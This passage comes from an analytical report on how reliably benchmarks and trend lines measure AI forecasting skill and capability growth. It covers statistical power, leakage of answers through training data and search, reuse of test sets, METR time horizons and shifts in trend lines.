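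The last column of the table gives the estimated number of independent questions needed to detect each gap reliably, based on the earlier formula. As before, the estimate assumes that the differences between two forecasters' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Test | AI system | Compared with | Gap | Questions used | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, backtest | 0.0934 | 0.0952 (human crowd) | 0.0018 | 177 | about 97,000 |
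| AIA Forecaster, backtest | 0.1076 | 0.1110 (superforecasters) | 0.0034 | 498 | about 27,000 |
| AIA Forecaster, live | 0.1002 | 0.1111 (market prices) | 0.0109 | 64 | about 2,600 |

If the true standard deviation were half as large, the numbers in the last column would fall to a quarter, but all three tests would still be far too small to show who forecasts better. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this for the 64 markets. Small tests rarely find a difference, so parity is easiest to claim with few questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) mentions a 2024 claim, based on 31 questions, that 12 combined models rivalled a human crowd. A test of that size can reliably detect only a Brier score gap of 0.10 or more, which is larger than the crowd's entire score in the first row.

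Alur and colleagues also ran a backtest with 1,610 questions, drawn from 322 markets at five dates each. The system did worse than market prices (0.1258 against 0.1106). If score differences within a market correlate at 0.8, the 1,610 questions provide about as much information as 380 independent ones. The system did better than the market in the live test, but 64 markets are too few to tell whether that reversal was more than luck.

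The effect of removing news search was large enough to see in the live test. Without search, the system's Brier score was 0.3609, worse than always forecasting 50%. In a ForecastBench backtest, removing search had only raised the score from 0.1140 to 0.1230. Recent news probably matters more for markets that are about to close, so the backtest was a poor guide to how much search would help in the live test.

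Metaculus has seen tuning fail to carry over to live questions. It optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 by rewarding forecasts close to those of the site's human community, and the new prompt beat the old one on that measure. But on about 350 live questions in autumn 2025, the new prompt scored +2.76 points per question and the old one +4.71. Perhaps imitating the community was the wrong goal, because its forecasts can be out of date. The reversal may also be noise, since similar bots' averages have a margin of error of three or four points on 300 questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring 2026 contest, in which a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh among 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself.

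The top search provider also kept changing across three seasons in 2025, and none had a significant advantage, so a builder who switched to the previous season's winner was probably responding to chance. In spring 2026, eleven bots used the same model with different search set-ups, and the best two finished 0.24 points apart. If eleven bots are equally good and each bot's average score has a standard error of 2 points, the luckiest will finish about 3 points above the group's mean.

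Most bot builders do not test systematically. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prize-winning builders for *Programming Prescience*, and only two described running backtests. One of the two thought a useful test needed at least 30 to 50 questions and perhaps more than 100, at about a dollar each. Even a 100-question test can reliably detect only Brier score differences of 0.056 or more, and few changes to a bot make that much difference.

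### How answers leak into a backtest

Test answers leak most directly through the model's training data. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. They measured knowledge on 1,340 of these, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 76% of them, when guessing would have scored about 27%. But when each answer came with a choice between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value", GPT-5 chose the first for only 38% of facts. It still answered correctly for about 61% of the facts it marked as unknown. A tester who kept only the questions that a model marks as unknown would therefore keep many leaked ones.

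Some researchers tell the model to answer as if the date were earlier. When Qian and colleagues did this, GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed. Developers' stated training cut-offs are also imprecise. Llama-3.3-70B's stated cut-off is December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found that models could not fully feign ignorance when forecasting. They asked nine models 477 questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on questions that resolved afterwards, and the instruction closed only 48% of this gap. Reading the models' reasoning did not help to find the leaks. Almost 99% of the reasoning text from models trained to reason at length was free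 of later information, yet these models had a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

Leakage may not explain all of that gap. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training cut-offs, so the models could not have memorised any outcome. Four of them still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061, because a model's background knowledge becomes outdated. Li and colleagues have stronger evidence of leakage from questions that resolved in late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, which was better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose data did not. The two did about equally well on questions whose outcomes neither could have known. This comparison rules out harder questions as the cause, but DeepSeek's more recent background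 knowledge could still account for part of the difference.

Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate leakage from fresh knowledge or skill, however many questions people use. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on old questions, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1. They also show why a faint leak matters. Let h be the forecast the model would have made honestly, o the outcome, and w the fraction of the distance from h to o that the leak moves the forecast. Then:

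Leaked forecast = (1 − w)h + wo

Leaked Brier score = (1 − w)² × (h − o)²

Suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens. The Brier score is then 0.36. A leak with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09, a drop 75% as large as full knowledge of the outcome would produce. Leaks help most on outcomes that would have surprised an honest forecaster, so a backtest on past disasters would be especially vulnerable.

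To measure leakage, testers need information from outside the backtest. If they know the model's training cut-off, they can look for a sudden jump in error there, since forecasting skill should change gradually but memory of outcomes ends at the cut-off. They can also compare the model with a similar one whose training ended too early to include any of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to leading models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cut-off. They found no significant leakage at the cut-off in five models that the usual before-and-after comparison would have flagged, though they could have missed small leaks.

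Search is another route. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's date filter to find pages from before each of 393 questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. They describe four ways this happened:

- The owners of a page had updated it. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
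- A sidebar showed new headlines. A 2016 article carried a link to a story about a missile launch in December 2023.
- The date was wrong. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- Something was missing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether one would start by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues chose 93 questions from 2025 for which a page revealed the answer, so their results show the effect of leakage in bad cases. A model given only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, no better than with no pages, while strongly leaking pages improved its score to 0.108. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked, and removing every forecast that their detector flagged changed the Brier score by 0.0002. But the detector had missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a manual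 check. Even at a rate of 1.65%, if each forecast draws on 30 results and leaks are independent, 39% of forecasts will include at least one leak.

Hindsight can also affect which pages and questions a tester gets, even when the material can look as if it predates the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. Only the events of January 6, 2021 made that article relevant to the search. Similarly, journalists write less about a company after it shuts down, so a tester who draws questions from later news will rarely ask about its future.

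### How AI systems do against skilled humans

Live tests are safe from these leaks, and by late 2026 the best AI systems scored close to the best humans on them. In Metaculus' FutureEval contests, a team of ten leading bots competes against a team of professional forecasters. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each contest.

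| Contest | Bots' average score | Significant lead for humans? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the humans did, and a score of −0.26 means 0.3% lower. The p-value for the summer result, 0.935, implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could really be ahead by six points. In the spring contest, Metaculus chose the bot team using questions that the professionals did not answer, so luck in qualifying could not raise the team's score in the match. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, and nine had done so in the spring.

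Live tests also cast doubt on early claims of parity. Bots trailed professionals by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024, the same year Phan and colleagues announced superhuman forecasting. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Phan and colleagues used a different system and compared it with a crowd.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that the adjustment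 becomes less reliable with time. Early standings can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary table in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

ForecastBench also gives entrants the current market price for questions that come from prediction markets, so an entrant can do well by copying that price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters had beaten the price after correcting for the number of tests, although the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median both came close. Their scores may therefore be similar in large part because both had the same market prices.

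Results from other live contests are consistent with FutureEval's. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, on August 20. The contest was still running, and de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches before kick-off. The 416 forecasts covered only 104 outcomes, too few to separate models that mostly make the same predictions.

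### Twenty-nine models that forecast measles

More capable models usually forecast better, but *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found an exception. Models saw the start of a series that grows faster and faster and may then turn down, such as an epidemic, and gave a range of likely future values. On 1,339 measles outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy across 29 models was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 (95% interval −0.69 to −0.03) for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. At twenty weeks, the more capable models had extended the growth too far, which raised the top of their ranges well above what happened.

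In a simulated strategy game, more capable models got worse scores on long-range forecasts when they had to give a full range of values for a quantity. The usual yes-or-no scoring hid this, because the same models got better Brier scores on questions about whether the quantity would pass a threshold. A Brier score can't exceed 1, whereas a forecast of a quantity can be wrong by any amount. For one Brazilian hyperinflation series, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

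With 1,339 outbreaks, each model's accuracy can be measured precisely, but there are only 29 models, and related ones probably make similar errors. When two quantities both cluster by developer, the design effect for their correlation is roughly 1 + (m − 1) × r₁ × r₂, where m is the number of models per developer and r₁ and r₂ are the correlations within developers. If the models came in groups of five and both correlations were 0.5, the 29 would count as about 14 independent models. The 95% interval around −0.41 would then run from about −0.8 to +0.1 and would no longer exclude zero.

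Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but mostly with the same models, so these results add new kinds of data but few independent models. Their controlled comparisons are more convincing. More capable models did better when growth was linear before a crash. Merrill and colleagues also correctly predicted that influenza, which grows less explosively, would not show the reversal. Within the Llama-3.1 family, both greater size and further training after the initial phase increased errors on the epidemic-like series. The reversal on the strategy game also remained when they left out each developer in turn or kept one model per release line. The evidence that models can over-extend rapid growth is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the link with capability remains very uncertain.

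### Questions written by machines

Live tests need many new questions, and people take a long time to write and resolve them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents do both. Some agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and others filtered these down to 1,499 that would resolve by the end of 2025. About 29% resolved yes. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

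The questions were of good quality. Expert forecasters accepted 75.2% of a sample without reservation and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. From 100 questions that an expert resolved by hand, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions should have been cancelled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that about 5% of the automatic resolutions were wrong. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134, both better than the 0.206 of a forecaster who knew only the base rate, so skill does improve scores on these questions. However, Gemini 3 Pro also resolved most of the questions. If it misreads evidence in the same way when forecasting and when resolving, some errors will favour it, although only 2 of the 100 answers checked had yes and no reversed.

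If its 1,499 questions were independent, the test could reliably detect a Brier gap of about 0.014, compared with 0.07 for 64 questions. But 121 of the 1,499 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, 61 concerned Iran's nuclear programme, and all covered the same few months. If the questions behave like groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide about as much information as 680 independent questions, and the detectable gap rises to 0.021, which is still much smaller than with 64 questions.

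The method would help less with AI risk. Bosse and colleagues identified 12 topics, and none was AI, though they suggest it as a future focus. Agents could write a thousand questions about benchmark scores, company revenue and reported incidents, but many of the answers would depend on the same few companies. Unless an AI catastrophe happened, every question about whether one would occur would resolve no.

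### What happened when people reused test sets

Test sets can also become less reliable with repeated use. Machine learning researchers have long reused test sets, and much of the evidence is reassuring. In Kaggle contests, entrants see their scores on one part of a hidden test set while they work, and Kaggle ranks them at the end on another part. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores across 120 contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting, despite repeated submissions.

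Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for about a decade. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Later models' gains should have shrunk on the new photographs if researchers had been fitting the quirks of the old ones. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues had selected the new photographs.

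These test sets were large. Suppose 1,000 unrelated models each have a true accuracy of 75%. On 10,000 photographs, the luckiest model will appear about 1.4 points more accurate than it is. On 100 cases, the luckiest will appear about 14 points more accurate. On ten cases, about 56 of the 1,000 models will get a perfect score.

Developers train language models on web pages that may include the test, a problem that Kaggle's entrants did not have. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues tested models on a benchmark of real software bugs. Given only a description of the bug, without the code, models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for software outside the benchmark. This suggests that they had memorised some of the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of this benchmark,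 after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Many of the problems that models kept failing also had faulty tests, which lowered scores even as memorisation raised them.

Developers can also choose which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors too high. But one version may really be better. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would separate real improvement from luck.

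### Limiting what each test reveals

Someone who sees an exact score after every attempt can raise their score without any skill. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no cases. A tester submits 100 sets of random answers, flips every answer in each set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote for each case. The combined answers will get about 79% of the hidden cases right, and about 50% of new ones. With 10,000 hidden cases, the same method gets only about 53% of them right.

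Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a scoreboard, the Ladder, to prevent this. The organiser picks a step size, such as 0.01, and follows three rules:

1. For each submission, calculate the error on the hidden cases, but do not publish it.
2. If the error is lower than the best published one by more than the step, publish the new error, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

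If the best published error is 0.20, a submission with an error of 0.195 leaves it unchanged, but one with 0.183 lowers it to 0.18. Random answers almost never beat a good entry by a full step, so their scores stay hidden and can't be used to build the majority vote. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n hidden cases, the published best error is probably within about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best error, ignoring a constant factor. With 1,000 submissions, this margin is 0.12 for 10,000 cases and 0.49 for 100. For ten cases it is 0.97, which is useless because error rates always lie between 0 and 1.

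The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues (2015) serves analysts who want to check many ideas and not just compete for the best score. The analyst has full access to a training set and can ask questions about a hidden one only through a program. For each question, such as how accurate a rule is, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the answer on both sets.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the idea held up.
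3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden set's answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise prevents the analyst from working out individual hidden cases. In a simulation with 10,000 hidden cases and random labels, an analyst who chose variables using an ordinary holdout set got an apparent accuracy above 60%, although the true accuracy was 50%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

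The threshold must exceed the differences that chance produces. With 10,000 hidden cases, it can be a few percentage points. With ten cases and a true accuracy of 75%, chance moves the measured accuracy by about 14 points in either direction, so a threshold that rarely gives false alarms would have to be near 30 points. A predictor could then be overfitted by 20 points without the program detecting it.

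A benchmark for dangerous knowledge might have thousands of questions, and either method could protect its scores from repeated testing. But to check whether those scores predict uplift, evaluators need models whose uplift they have measured, and each model counts as at most one case. With about ten such models, they can safely use the held-out ones only once.

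## Capability trends fitted to released models

Few models have a measured uplift, but hundreds have public benchmark scores. Analysts therefore fit many capability predictors to released models and extrapolate to models that don't exist yet. This takes little effort, but analysts can use only the models that developers happened to release. The strongest of these are also the most recent, and a handful of developers built them using similar methods.

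### One scale for many benchmarks

An old benchmark is too easy to separate new models, and a new one is too hard to separate old ones. To cover a longer period, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a score depends on three numbers:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 would score 79%.

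A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. The fit has about 250 adjustable numbers, or roughly five scores for each. A mild penalty on large values shrinks the estimates somewhat. One capability number per model is a crude summary. For example, Claude models score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images.

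Ho and colleagues plotted capability against release date, which is not in the equation. Among models that set a record on release, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that line gives a capability of 4.4 units by October 2028.

Ho and colleagues also checked how well the line would have forecast past results. When they fitted it only to models from before September 2024, its forecast for the following year was slightly too low. Every model that set a record in that year was a *reasoning model*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers had deliberately picked a date just before these models arrived, as close to the worst time for a forecast as they could find. This made the test harder than it would have been with a typical date, but it is only one test.

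When the researchers allowed the trend line to change slope once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio, 1.95, was just below their twofold threshold for flagging an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their procedure flagged one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

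*Observational scaling laws* use benchmark scores to predict performance that is harder to measure, such as how well a model works as an agent carrying out a task over many steps. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed about 100 public models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few common factors, each a weighted sum of scores, capture most of the differences between them. Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts performance on the harder task from these factors. In their account, model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into the factors, so an analyst can pool families built in different ways. They found that GPT-4's performance as an agent could be precisely predicted from simple benchmarks, and that results from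 small models could be used to predict abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large ones.

The models come from about 20 families. If each family had five models whose errors correlated at 0.8, the effective sample size would be about 24. That is enough to estimate a few factors. But GPT-4 is one model, and predicting its performance correctly is weak evidence that the method would work for a later model trained in a new way.

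### METR's time horizons

A capability of 2.65 means nothing to most people. METR measures capability in human working time instead, using a method that Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced. METR does the following:

1. It pays skilled people to attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure.
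2. It runs the model on each task several times.
3. It fits a logistic curve for that model, where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes: ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t
4. It finds the t at which p is 50%, which is 2^(a/b). This is the model's *time horizon*.
5. It plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the best models and draws a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

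For example, a model with a = 7 and b = 1 has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. Even among tasks as long as the 50% horizon, the model's chance of success can vary from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest.

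The logistic curve requires a task's difficulty to rise linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that requirement and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are almost equally easy for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows them as equal tenfold steps. Their curves also predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version did, by all 12 of their measures.

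This matters less for the trend than it might seem. Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an abstract ability score unrelated to minutes, and after rescaling, these scores nearly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability well but express it in a misleading unit.

### Old forecasts and new models

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

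The table extends both 2025 estimates from a horizon of one hour in March 2025, roughly that of the best model at the time. The GPT-5 figure is METR's measurement, the figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the last figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
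|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 4 hours | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 hours | 6.7 hours | about 12 hours |
| Best public model, November 2026 | 7.2 hours | 32 hours | up to 27 hours (new tasks) |

The fit to six years of data did much worse than the four-month line. By February 2026, its forecast was a quarter of the measured horizon, while the four-month line stayed within a factor of two throughout. This doesn't mean analysts should fit only the latest models. In March 2025, the four-month estimate reflected a possible acceleration and was based on about a year of releases. If progress had returned to its old pace, that estimate would now be cited as a textbook case of overfitting.

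The measurements have also become much less precise. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its older tasks, because few of them are that long. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment and colleagues therefore used new, harder tasks, so their results don't continue the earlier series. Joining the two measurements, 12 hours in February and 27 in November, gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's own estimate. Either the new tasks give the same model a shorter horizon or the February figure was too high.

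In January 2026, the old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress was accelerating and raised the median forecast to 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. But in November the best public model measured 27 hours on the new tasks, close to the January forecast. Whether that forecast was good depends on how the new tasks compare with the old ones.

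Ho and colleagues' line passed a live test of a sort. They converted capability to time horizon with a formula fitted to METR's earlier data:

Horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

At 0.55 units a year, this formula implies a doubling time of 4.1 months, with a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months from the interval around the slope. METR's later estimate of 3.6 months falls inside that range. Elsewhere, the paper gives a doubling time of about five months. Long forecasts are fragile under the same formula, because an error of 0.19 units doubles or halves the horizon. Ho and colleagues projected a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

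### How few models set the slope

Only models that beat all their predecessors count towards a frontier line, so each year adds just a few points. Suppose five such models appear at equal intervals over a year, and each measured horizon is typically off by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. If the true doubling time is four months, the fitted one could easily be anywhere from 2.8 to 6.8 months. Twelve models spread over six years would give a much more precise estimate, placing a seven-month doubling time between 6.4 and 7.7 months. But that estimate would be a six-year average, and the current pace may be different.

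The estimated doubling time therefore depends heavily on the start date. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2024 figure is about six months, whereas Kwa and colleagues had suggested four months for the same year's models.

A trend line fitted to the frontier can also switch from one company's models to another's. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each developer's best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale. The frontier sped up about twofold in 2024, but only because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and then took over the frontier. On nostalgebraist's reading, each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason,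 the large-scale training of reasoning models. If so, the two accelerations amount to about one independent case, though an analyst who sees only the combined line might count two and expect a third.

According to its page, METR also had not measured some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. It warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

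The choice of tasks affects the horizon more than the doubling time. If every human time in the data were twice as long, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the horizons of recent models would be too low.

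Other kinds of work give very different horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to tasks such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian note that for video understanding, how long a task takes a human hardly predicted whether a model would succeed, so a horizon means little there.

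Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, the extrapolated doubling time would still be right. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, which would mean the slope is wrong for such work too. Four months at one company is thin evidence, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives another reason to suspect the slope. It found an acceleration on three of four metrics, all based heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models. The fourth metric had only about a year of data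 from before reasoning models, too little to show an acceleration reliably.

### When the pattern changed

In the early 2020s, researchers found tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes 11 such tasks that won prizes in a contest. In one, the model had to give a well-known saying a new ending, and larger models tended to recite the original. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei et al., 2022) reports results on the same 11 tasks for models trained with up to five times as much compute. As size increased, performance still fell on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one.

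So for most of the tasks, a line fitted to the earlier models sloped the wrong way for the next ones. The contest had selected tasks on which performance declined, so some weakening of the decline was to be expected, but luck in selection can't easily explain a recovery. In the measles study, more capable models made poor long-range epidemic forecasts, and that pattern could reverse in the same way.

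Reasoning models caused problems for a different kind of predictor, one based on how models reach their answers. When models get every question on a benchmark right, their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to keep using such benchmarks by comparing the models' solutions. A language model judge compares two correct solutions, one from a new model and one from an older model of known capability. The researchers turned these comparisons into capability estimates and checked them on harder questions that the judge had not seen.

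For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models. This is a real improvement over a weak baseline, which assumes no progress. A simple trend line would probably have beaten that baseline too.

The researchers then tested how the method would have performed in early 2025 by calibrating it for mathematics on models from late 2024. The error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which the method underrated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length of the solutions did not account for all of the error. Evaluators relying on this method in early 2025 would have underrated the models that had improved most.

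The most recent trend break is in *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. On the fitted line, loss fell more in the nine months after the bend than in the three years before it.

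A line with one bend has four parameters: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend. Fitting four parameters to at most 13 points would normally be a reason for doubt. A sevenfold change is too large to dismiss as a chance result of where the bend falls, but the steep part covers less than a year and only one company.

The cause of the steep part of the trend is also disputed. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. If so, the steep part is a catch-up and the trend should flatten. If AI is instead speeding up the research, the trend may stay steep or get steeper. Both explanations fit the same data points, so only results from later models can distinguish them.

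The Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index called MCI show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. The measures also differ in a simpler way, because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A company that used loss as its risk indicator would have had an alarm in 2026, while one that used the indices would not, and it isn't yet clear which would have been right.

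### Training compute as a predictor

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is the simplest capability predictor. Developers know it before they test the model, and leaked test answers can't distort it. Lawmakers like it for similar reasons. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

Ho and colleagues related capability to compute, F, with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

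C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the training method, which rises as algorithms improve. Estimating k requires models that share a method and differ only in size. Only three families had enough data, each with four models and all of them versions of Meta's Llama. Their k values were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Using this average, the compute needed to reach a given capability was estimated to fall about sixfold a year. But b is the part of capability that k doesn't explain, and k was estimated from 12 models from one company, so the plausible range for the annual fall ran from 1-fold (no change) to 50-fold.

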